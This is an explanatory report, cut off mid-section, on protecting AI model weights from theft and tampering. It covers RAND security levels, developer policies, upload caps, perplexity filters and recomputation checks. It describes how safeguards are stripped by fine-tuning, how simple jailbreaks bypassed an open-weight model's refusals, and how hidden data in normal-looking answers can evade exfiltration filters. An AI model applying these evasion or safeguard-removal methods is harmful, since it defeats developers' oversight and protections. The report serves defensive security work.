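# Detecting and Preventing AI Model Weight Leaks and the Removal of Safeguards

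## Model weights, leaks and the removal of safeguards

The weights of an AI model are numbers learned in training, which adjusts them in small steps until the model's output improves. When a language model runs, software turns the user's text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and produces a likely next piece of text. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing power can run the model with ordinary software and can also alter it.

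OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and offer those models only as a service. These are called closed models. Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and other companies, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Closed weights may leak, meaning that they spread without authorisation. Anyone who has a model's weights, whether or not they obtained them legitimately, could remove its safeguards, which are measures that stop it from, for example, helping with a cyberattack.

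### How large the weights are, and why a copy is final

Developers measure a model's size in parameters, here meaning individual weights, and store each one in a fixed number of bits. A model with one trillion parameters takes up two terabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, or one terabyte at 8 bits, which is less precise. Kimi K3, Moonshot's open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026). It therefore takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits or 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits, and would fit on one or two portable hard drives.

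In its study of how to secure model weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) counted their large size as an advantage for defenders, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a transfer of a small file. The model's architecture, the design into which the weights fit, is small enough for an engineer to memorise and take elsewhere.

Weights are worth taking because training a model costs far more than using it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). At that rate, a hundred million tokens would cost less than $500. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, gives more recent prices for a test run of that length, an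 estimated $46 on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on another, DeepSeek V4-Pro. The workloads differ, so the comparison is rough, but almost anyone could afford these running costs.

Copying a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer may not notice the leak. Whoever holds the copy can run it on a private machine, with no connection to the developer, and share duplicates. A legal demand may remove the file from one website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it. According to AISI, an open release permanently ends the developer's ability to watch for misuse, repair safeguards as weaknesses appear, choose who has access or withdraw the model. The same is true of a leak once the copy is circulating publicly.

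### Four ways a model's abilities spread

Security specialists worry most about theft, in which an intruder, or an employee working for one, takes weights from the systems that hold them. Moving the data out of those systems is called exfiltration. The thief doesn't need a training budget or training data. The main thing the thief still lacks is the model's architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights.

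Weights also leak without a break-in, through people who have permission to hold them. A developer may share a model with researchers, early customers or a company that runs it on the developer's behalf, and one of these recipients may pass it on.

Open release gives model weights to the same people a leak would, but the developer chooses to do it, usually for good reasons. According to AISI, open weights let users run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own tasks, and rely on a version that no provider can change or discontinue. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to weights.

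Distillation transfers a model's abilities without transferring its weights. A company collects the model's answers to many questions and trains another model on them. The new model has its own weights and only approximates the original's behaviour. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that American security agencies issued a public warning about distillation by six China-based firms. The practice is sometimes loosely called "theft", as in the OECD incident database entry *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), which covers Anthropic's complaint that Chinese companies had extracted Claude's capabilities through networks of mass accounts. If the complaint is right, those companies obtained many of Claude's answers but none of its weights, so securing the weights would not have stopped them.

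### Safeguards in the weights and safeguards around them

A closed model usually has both inner and outer safeguards. Inner safeguards are part of the weights. The developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and the same weights produce these refusals and all the model's other output. Outer safeguards are separate programs and procedures that the developer runs, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, monitoring of customer use, and bans on accounts that abuse the model.

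Someone with a copy of the weights can run the model without any of the outer safeguards, because none of them is in the file. Refusals do come with the copy, and the holder has to change the model to remove them. One common method is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning is ordinary and mostly harmless; a hospital might fine-tune a model on its own discharge letters. Tampering is any change to a model's weights or internal activity that weakens its safeguards, whether or not anyone intended it. The hospital's model would count as tampered with if training on the letters made it refuse less often. A customer can even tamper with a closed model without holding its weights, if the developer sells fine-tuning as a service.

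Safeguards built into a model give much less protection than they appear to. Sella Nevo, whose team wrote the RAND study, said in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the guardrails away, so they "don't really matter". AISI makes the slightly weaker claim that refusal training is often easy to reverse. Removing safeguards is common. According to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which advertise that someone has removed the safeguards. This figure counts labels, so many of the models may be variants of a few base models, and many may be too weak to do much harm.

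The safeguards of some open-weight models can be bypassed with little need to alter the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in tests at Anthropic, a competitor of Zhipu, simple techniques got past the safeguards of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 between 64% and 100% of the time. None of these techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards in place. The difference partly reflects how the models are released, because Anthropic can add outer safeguards on its own service that a downloaded model lacks.

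Moonshot has instead tried to weaken the ability itself. Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the company measured and deliberately reduced the model's capacity to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) before publishing its weights in November 2026. Removing refusals would not restore a missing skill, though further training might. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much Moonshot removed. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched a leading closed model of June 2026 on three simulated networks built for testing attacks, which suggests that it kept a good deal of offensive skill.

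### The leaks on record

RAND knew of at least one leak, and perhaps a second, that left a developer unable to take back what was then a leading model. It cites press reports from March 2023 about Meta's LLaMA and from January 2024 about a model by the French company Mistral.

Meta offered LLaMA's weights to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week a copy was on a public file-sharing network. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits each, small enough to download on a home connection. A leaked Mistral model appeared on Hugging Face at the end of January 2024 under the name "miqu". Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it.

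LLaMA leaked from a programme that gave weights to outsiders, and miqu leaked through a business relationship. Neither leak depended on defeating the developer's own security. The risk came from the number of people who had a copy, and a calculation by Nevo shows how fast it grows. Suppose a laboratory gives 50 employees full access to read the weights and is 98% confident that each is trustworthy. The chance that all 50 are trustworthy is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, which leaves about a 64% chance of a leak. With ten employees, the chance of a leak would be about 18%. The 98% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the result holds only if each person's decision is independent of the others'. Even so, the calculation makes a strong case for short access lists.

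These two leaks are a poor guide to how often theft occurs. Both became known because someone posted the files publicly. A government that stole weights for its own use would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out.

Several incidents reported as leaks in 2026 did not involve model weights. In April a group gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. Anthropic was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems, according to Fortune (2026). David Lindner, a security executive, told Fortune that this was nearly inevitable because thousands of people at those companies probably had access. A developer can cut off an intruder's access to a service, but it cannot do the same once someone has copied the weights. Anthropic also published about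 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error, according to the OECD entry. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that in September sellers were offering code from Mistral that resembled material from a leak in May, and that the company denied a new breach. Source code can help an attacker find a way in, but it does not contain the model's weights.

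### How long closed weights stay ahead

Keeping a model's weights secret is most useful while nobody can download a comparable model. For general ability, that period is now about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) places models on a common index of test scores and finds the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The overall leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot published the weights, and the lag grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

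In cybersecurity the lag is longer. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis by Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry for the research group Epoch AI, ranked GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the estimate is based on a score of 160 for GLM-5.3, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), and 171 for the best closed models. They warn that some of these scores rest on only a few tests. In July, AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025, and it later found from its work on Kimi K3.1 Pro that the gap had broadly held.

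All these figures depend on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers can prepare for questions they have seen. Three months may therefore be an underestimate. Raschka also points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released, and a thief inside a laboratory's network could take those models too.

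One objection to expensive security is that it may protect a lead of only a few months. Luisa Rodriguez put a version of this to Nevo, asking whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation arrives. Nevo answered that it depends on the thief's purpose. A stolen model does lose value in a contest between countries over who has the best models, but a model that can help someone do something terrible can still do so after its maker has moved on to a better one. This answer is persuasive about theft alone, but it leaves out open release. Once an equally dangerous model is free to download, guarding the older closed one prevents very little.

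Secrecy in that case gives defenders time, and the events of 2026 show how they can use it. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April, and Fasano and colleagues report that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, with similar skills and weak safeguards, followed about five months later. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 has since turned Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits, at a cost of roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. If the Mythos weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had similar abilities immediately, and defenders would have lost their head start. The count of vulnerabilities is Anthropic's own, and it does not show how many the software's owners repaired in time.

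### The order of the defences

Developers can defend against leaks and tampering in three stages. First, they can try to prevent leaks through secure premises and trustworthy staff, which RAND grades on a scale of five security levels, limits on how much data may leave the servers, and hardware that hides the weights even from the people who operate it. If the weights leak anyway, the developer has to recognise its model in someone else's hands. It can examine the weights if it can obtain them, or study the model's answers if the holder offers the model only as a service. Finally, a developer can try to train a model so that its safeguards survive fine-tuning, or at least take more work to remove.

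A company that publishes its model's weights does not need defences against weight theft, but depends much more on making the model resistant to alteration. A closed developer gives priority to preventing theft, because the safeguards outside the model no longer apply once someone steals the weights.

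## Rating the security of the places where weights are kept

Measures that keep out a hobbyist will not keep out an intelligence agency, so a developer has to decide whom it is defending against. RAND's May 2024 study provides a scale for this, and Anthropic still referred to it in the July 2026 version of its safety policy. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff from AI companies, and searched for evidence of real attacks on computer systems. It then listed ways to steal weights, classified attackers by their resources, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker it is likely to stop.

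### Attacks, attackers and levels

RAND lists 38 kinds of attack ("attack vectors") in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary computer intrusion: running unauthorised code, misusing genuine credentials, undermining the system that controls access, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as distillation and exploiting flaws in machine-learning software. The other four are access to isolated or protected networks, physical access to equipment, attacks through suppliers, and "human intelligence", which includes bribery, extortion and placing a recruit on the staff.

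Most of these attacks have happened somewhere. RAND included an attack only if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to cases that remain secret. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, because a company with flawless software can still lose its weights to an employee who takes a bribe.

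The five classes of attacker differ in staff, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints their definitions. The table lists each definition beside the matching security level and a few of the measures that RAND adds at that level.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Largest operation in that class | Some of the added measures |
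|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million; or an employee with privileged access | Insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
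| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | 100 people, one year, $10 million, with state infrastructure | Limits on output built into hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

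RAND's wording is more cautious at higher security levels. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" amateurs, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations.

To decide which defences belong at which level, RAND asked its experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. The score represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protection. Where an attack scored above 1 for a class, RAND included the defence against it in the benchmark for that class's level. Eight attacks scored 1 for the three weaker classes and more than 1 for state attackers, so a company that has only worried about criminals may not have considered them.

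Because the scores describe single operations, a system's level is a poor guide to how it would hold up under repeated attack. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run more than 100 standard operations a year. If a system had a hypothetical 95% chance of stopping any one of them, its chance of stopping ten independent attempts would be about 60% (0.95 to the power of 10). This problem affects any developer that interests several governments.

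### How an assessor would use the scale

RAND describes its benchmarks as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and sets out no official procedure for rating a company, but its framework suggests a way to do it. An assessor would begin by listing every place where the weights exist, including backups. RAND considers five environments: training, research, the developer's internal use, the public service, and copies that another organisation runs on its own premises.

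For each place, the assessor would ask which classes of attacker could reach the weights through each of the nine categories of attack, and compare the controls with RAND's benchmarks. The levels are cumulative, so a place that lacks important SL2 controls does not reach SL3 by having a few SL4 ones. A developer may use different controls to meet the same goal, and the assessor has to judge whether they are good enough.

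A developer's overall security rating can be no higher than the rating of its least protected copy of the weights. RAND explains that thieves can still steal the weights from a less secure copy, however good the security is elsewhere.

Alder, an invented developer, keeps its best model in four places: a training cluster, research servers, the servers that answer customers, and a nightly backup at a storage company. The first three meet the SL3 benchmark. Few employees can reach the weights there, they do so only through software that hinders copying, and sensitive actions need a second person's approval. The IT department set up the backup years ago for ordinary company files. The backup encrypts the weights but keeps the key in a shared folder, nobody logs who opens the files, and the security team does not know that this copy exists. SL2 calls for a proper key management system, logs of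 all sensitive interactions and monitoring of copies across the network. The backup therefore rates SL1 at best, and so does Alder as a whole. A lone professional with $10,000 might be able to steal the weights from the backup, even though a criminal group with $1 million probably could not steal them from the main servers.

Some invented probabilities show why the weakest copy matters so much. Suppose a determined attacker has a 2% chance of success against each of the three strong sites and a 40% chance against the backup, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 1 − (0.98³ × 0.6), or about 44%. Spending heavily to halve the risk at all three strong sites would reduce Alder's total risk only to about 42%, while deleting the backup would reduce it to about 6%.

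RAND treats moving all copies onto a few monitored systems as a critical part of SL2, because many other controls depend on it. But a single rating doesn't show how much a company has to fix. A company with SL1 protection everywhere would get the same rating as Alder, which could fix its problem in an afternoon, so an assessor should report the level of each place where weights are kept as well as the overall level.

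### What developers say about their own security

Anthropic grades its protections on its own scale, AI Safety Levels (ASL), and began to apply ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Despite the number, ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy history that on 14 May 2025 it amended a footnote on which attackers the ASL-3 security standard covers. The footnote had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. Judged by the attackers it covers, ASL-3 seems to fall somewhat short of SL3.

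The controls themselves look much more like SL3. In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding plan for ASL-3 security and said many of the measures were already in place. Access to weights would be temporary and require another person's approval. The company would run an insider-threat programme, search its premises for surveillance devices, and plant decoys, including fake model weights, to reveal intruders. RAND's SL3 benchmark includes a counterpart to each of these controls. A developer can evidently adopt much of a benchmark without promising to achieve the level of security it describes. This is reasonable, because having the controls does not guarantee that they will work.

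Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as version 3.0 in February 2026, changing its commitments. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, says that under the old policy the company had promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

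Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, still separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections. Security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" is only an industry recommendation, which would apply once models can replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, or can automate the work of top research teams in fields such as AI. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following these recommendations unilaterally. For defence against the best-resourced attackers, it instead promises research through "moonshot" security projects, which it had launched by April 2026.

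Anthropic has judged that at least one of its recent models, Mythos 5.1, is below the weapons threshold. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 could help someone with basic training make a known weapon but could not replace rare experts. For models at that lower threshold, the policy recommends precautions against "opportunistic" theft of weights, a standard close to RAND's description of SL2.

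The company says it made the change because a developer that paused alone would let rivals with weaker protections take the lead. This is a better argument about pausing than about security, because a company can keep training models while it improves its protections. The argument still has some merit, since a state that can steal weights from the least protected of several equally advanced laboratories has little need to steal them from the best protected one.

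Statements from other developers can be hard to place on RAND's scale. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies confidential computing for its highest-risk models. Confidential computing hides data from a machine's operator while the machine processes it. OpenAI has called for similar protection on AI chips. RAND includes confidential computing in its SL4 benchmark, but a system needs more than this one measure to reach SL4.

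All of these are companies' descriptions of themselves, though Anthropic provides for some outside scrutiny. It aims to have independent reviewers examine its risk reports, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, has been able to request such reviews and approve the reviewer. These reviews are useful, but they examine the company's account of its risks rather than try to break into its servers. Anthropic's 2024 plan also included hiring outside specialists to simulate attacks. Neither arrangement amounts to an independent finding that the company meets a particular RAND level.

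### Audits and simulated attacks

An outsider can check a developer's security by auditing it, which means comparing the actual controls with a standard, or by red-teaming, which means attacking the systems with the owner's permission. Gekker and colleagues (July 2026) conclude that neither practice is ready for this use. Standards for AI security, including RAND's levels, have multiplied, but companies and regulators still lack practical ways to verify compliance. For some attacks specific to AI, there are no reliable tools to test the defences.

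According to Gekker and colleagues, companies can hire red teams that imitate criminal groups and some leading state hackers, often at a high price. No commercial team can fully imitate the most capable states. Companies also tend to underfund their red teams, forbid realistic tactics, or fail to fix the flaws the teams find.

The paper proposes written specifications for the most demanding tests. A red team that lacks a state's skills would be given some access at the start, such as an employee's credentials, entry to the building or a connection to the internal network. This is a sensible substitute because it shows what would happen after the outer defences had failed. The specifications could also set deadlines for repairs, for example two weeks for urgent flaws and four for other serious ones, followed by a second test. For audits, the paper suggests rotating the assessors and barring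 them from selling advice to the companies they assess. It also cites the American nuclear regulator, which stations at least two inspectors full-time at every reactor site, as a model for continuous checking.

The paper ranks "assessment and auditing protocols" seventh in importance among its priorities, and specifications for top-tier red-teaming second in cost-effectiveness. These rankings rest on the opinions of a small group. The researchers held five scoping interviews to help build a list of projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added to the list and scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven more experts estimated the effort each project would take, and the researchers counted existing work on it from public sources. They calculated cost-effectiveness as

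importance ÷ (effort × (number of existing efforts + 1)).

The "+1" stands for the proposed new project, on the assumption that it and the existing ones would contribute equally.

The exact rankings are not very reliable. Before averaging the importance scores, the researchers converted the five possible marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Auditing averaged 36.83. If all fourteen participants scored it, one person changing a 4 to a 5 would have added about 6.4 points and moved it from seventh place to fourth. The published list of the most cost-effective priorities also omits auditing, although its raw score of 1.74 was the second highest, ahead of red-teaming at 1.27.

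Some of the authors also stand to gain from the recommendations. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI laboratories and governments, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. According to the paper, several recommendations, including those on auditing and red-teaming, match Irregular's services and could expand its market. Irregular's researchers also helped to design the interviews and the workshop. RAND told the paper's independent reviewers about these interests and asked them to look for features of the method that could favour the authors' businesses. Lahav also co-wrote RAND's 2024 study, so people at Irregular helped to develop both the scale and the argument for paying someone to apply it.

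The main finding, that there are no agreed audit methods, does not depend on the rankings, so a reader who doubts the scores can still accept it. It is also consistent with Anthropic's policy, which relies on reviews of written reports.

### Paperwork and the top level

One objection to security levels is that they reward paperwork. A company can buy the recommended products, write the recommended policies and keep a register of risks without becoming much harder to rob. Gekker and colleagues warn that companies may aim for a higher rating instead of improving their defences.

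RAND would reply that the level refers to the attacker a system stops, and that the benchmark is only a guide to what this usually takes. The benchmarks also require more testing as they rise. SL2 calls for outside reviews, SL3 for an elite external red team with access to the company's designs and code, and SL4 for repeated attempts to remove the weights from the developer's own systems. This is a good answer if the company gives its testers enough freedom and acts on what they find. For now the scale rests mainly on expert judgement, and no one has shown that companies with higher ratings suffer fewer thefts. Gekker and colleagues say research is still needed on that question and on whether two assessors would reach the same rating.

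RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and differed over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also said that a developer could not be secure unless it cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others called unnecessary or impractical. These disputes will be hard to settle with evidence, because many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

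A second objection is that SL5 is out of reach. In 2024 RAND itself wrote that achieving it was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. RAND added that ordinary commercial products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. Developers can isolate stored weights from every network, but a model that serves customers needs a network connection.

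SL5 still belongs on the scale for two reasons. RAND left out measures that would need novel research or whose feasibility was unknown, so the remaining obstacles are mostly engineering, money and inconvenience. And even the most capable states mount only a handful of top-priority operations, so a developer that stops at SL4 would still keep out nearly all other attackers. But some SL5 measures may take years to build, and a closed model now keeps its lead over downloadable ones for only a few months. Work on SL5 that starts today will therefore protect a later model, and it is worth the cost only if losing that model would be much more dangerous than losing a current one.

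### Why ideas are harder to guard than weights

A developer also has to protect what its researchers know. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extend RAND's scale to "algorithmic insights", the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. For language models tested between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given performance about every eight months. Stolen weights give a thief one finished model, but a thief who steals a training method can use it to improve every later model, provided they have the computing power, data and engineers to apply it.

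Weights are large files, and from SL2 upwards a developer keeps them only on its servers, but an insight may exist in code, documents, messages between colleagues and the memories of everyone who has worked on it. It may also be very short, so a cap on how much data may leave the servers does not protect it. Participants in RAND's workshop said that someone could give away even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, in casual conversation at a party.

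Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 kinds of attack on insights, in the same nine categories. Six are new, and most of these involve people more than computers, such as drawing information out of staff in conversation, recruiting former employees or reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The 20 experts who took part considered human intelligence operations the most serious threat. They also judged that amateurs could carry out several of the attacks, because these succeed mainly through the defender's mistakes.

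The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. The report sets out five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, against the same five classes of attacker. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. The compartments become formal at ISL3 and are separated by encryption at ISL4. At ISL5, nobody may belong to two of the most sensitive compartments. This rule is especially awkward for AI researchers, who often make progress by combining ideas from different areas.

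Other requirements also become much stricter at the higher levels. ISL4 strictly limits international travel and requires staff to report their relationships, and ISL5 includes living quarters on site. Experts in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that shielded rooms and similar physical measures were worth the money, while those with intelligence backgrounds mostly thought them essential for defending against states.

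A developer can protect its weights and its insights at different levels. It might reasonably choose SL4 for the weights and ISL2 for the insights if it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. Protecting the insights more strongly than the weights would make less sense, because the weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them.

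## Limiting and checking what leaves the servers

The weights of a leading model fill a terabyte or more. In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt argued that developers could use this size to make the weights harder to steal. An inference server, which holds the weights and produces the model's answers, has to send text to customers, but text takes up little data. If a device on the outgoing cable caps the total data sent, an intruder who controls every server behind it still cannot send the weights out faster than the cap allows.

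Limiting outgoing data appeals to defenders because counting the bits that pass through a cable is much easier than securing all the software on thousands of machines. Greenblatt suggests using a cable that physically cannot carry much data and putting several independent meters on it, some made from unusual hardware in case a supplier has tampered with the standard kind.

### How tight the cap could be

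An upload limit protects best if a model sends out less data over its lifetime than its weights take up. Greenblatt thought this might be possible for a company's most powerful model. Efficient training uses about 20 tokens of text per parameter. A developer that expected customers to generate vastly more text than the model was trained on would do better to spend more on training and sell a better model. On this reasoning, the number of tokens generated might be fairly close to the number of parameters.

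He illustrated the point with an imagined future model that has 100 terabytes of weights and writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of 8 billion people, or 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens in all. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the books would total about 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

The figure of 0.1 bits per token is the weak point. To approach it, the developer would run a weaker model, one whose theft would do little harm, on both sides of the cap. The weaker model predicts most of what the stronger one will write, so the protected servers only have to send the information needed to correct its predictions. Fabien Roger tried this with small models and got below 1 bit per token, but 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures.

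The difference matters at today's volumes. A service that sends out a terabyte of text a day produces about 250 billion tokens, at four bytes each. At 1 bit per token, six months of answers come to 5.6 terabytes, more than five times the size of a one-terabyte model. At 0.1 bits, they come to 0.56 terabytes, less than the model's size, so the cap could block the theft outright. Greenblatt expected the scheme to work less well for cheaper models with heavy use.

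Developers can also reduce how much data leaves the servers. Customers' prompts travel inwards, so they need not count towards the limit on outgoing data, and the model's intermediate reasoning can usually stay on the servers. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, a paper from April 2026, includes a more drastic design that puts the most capable model behind the strictest limit. That model gives very short answers to questions from a less capable model, which writes the full text for the customer.

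Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could fairly cheaply force a thief to break physical security. He gave a 60% chance to the more modest claim that compressing answers and restricting uploads is a useful line of defence. Both figures are personal guesses. He says he is not a security expert, and he thought the answer depended heavily on usage figures that only the AI companies have.

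Anthropic adopted a first version of the idea a year later. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" on the environments that hold its weights, and calls them more experimental than its other new measures. Anthropic did not publish the size of the cap. It expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult to remove the weights before someone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. Anthropic also reported that setting the limits had a side benefit, because its staff first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

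The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives stricter guidance. Operators would enforce the cap in hardware and set it according to the model's size, so that it holds even if all detection fails.

### How long a leak would take

A simple formula gives the time a thief needs:

time to leak = size of the weights ÷ (outgoing data per day × share of it the attacker can use)

If a model has 1 terabyte of weights and its service sends out 1 terabyte of text a day, an attacker who could use the whole channel would need 1 ÷ (1 × 1) = 1 day to steal the weights. An attacker who could use only 0.5% of it would need 1 ÷ (1 × 0.005) = 200 days. A terabyte a day is realistic for a very large service. Greenblatt cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, which at six bytes a word is 600 gigabytes.

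Compressing the weights shortens every such estimate. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) modelled a fall from months to days, but its main tests of how well compressed models worked used small ones, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

Slowing a theft is useful even if it doesn't prevent it. Closed models stay only a few months ahead of downloadable ones, so a thief who needed 200 days might end up with a model little better than those already available for free. A longer theft also gives the defender more chances to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so the chance that a theft lasting *T* days goes undetected is (1 − *p*)ᵀ. If *p* is 1%, a one-day theft goes undetected 99% of the time and a 200-day theft about 13% of the time.

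How well a limit works therefore depends on the share of the traffic that an attacker can use. Developers can cap maintenance connections and system logs at a tiny volume, but they can't restrict the model's answers as tightly, because customers pay for them. Language allows many acceptable wordings, so an intruder who controls what the inference server sends can hide information in answers that read normally, a technique called steganography. An accomplice posing as a customer can then receive it.

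### Filters on the text

The crudest check is a pattern filter, which tests whether outgoing data is text in the expected format, has a plausible length, and matches a request that a customer actually sent. It stops anyone who tries to send the weights as an ordinary file, but it doesn't catch data hidden in a well-formed answer. Brown and colleagues assume that a competent thief will get past it.

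Adam Karvonen proposed a better filter in 2024, in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration*. Perplexity measures how surprising a piece of text is to a language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave each token before processing it. If a small model gives each token a probability of about one in ten, the perplexity is about 10. If the tokens were drawn at random from a vocabulary of 200,000, the perplexity would typically be 200,000 or more. Karvonen's filter runs a small model over all outgoing text and blocks or flags text whose perplexity is too high.

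The filter can make many mistakes and still be useful. Karvonen calculated that if a developer let 1 gigabyte a day through unchecked, a thief would need 2,000 days to move 2 terabytes of weights that way. At 100 megabytes of flagged text a day, the theft would take 20,000 days. He expected images and audio to be harder to check.

A commenter objected that the filter does not work against an intruder with full control of the data centre, who can still hide information in text that reads naturally. The commenter added that if a small model can predict the text well, the developer might as well use that model to compress the text and then enforce a hard limit on the number of bits sent out. Karvonen replied that the filter is most useful when the intruder controls only some of the machines, and that a developer can apply it before compressing. The commenter is right about the worst case, but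 the filter adds little overhead and reduces how much a thief can pack into each answer, so it makes sense to use it alongside a hard limit, though not instead of one.

### Recomputing the answers

In November 2025, Roy Rinberg and four colleagues published a scheme in which a separate, trusted server recomputes a sample of a model's answers and looks for words the model should not have chosen. The scheme relies on the fact that many answers would pass as natural English, but a particular model using a particular set of random numbers would give very few of them.

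The scheme depends on how a language model picks each token. The model computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more likely token. The software then adds some randomness, using numbers from a generator that starts from a value called the seed. The same seed always produces the same numbers.

Many services add the randomness by the Gumbel-Max rule. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, a companion paper with several of the same authors, write it as

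chosen token = the token *i* with the largest value of ℓᵢ + *T* × gᵢ

where ℓᵢ is the token's logit, gᵢ is a random number that the seed determines, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how varied the answers are. Once the seed is fixed, only one token can win at each position.

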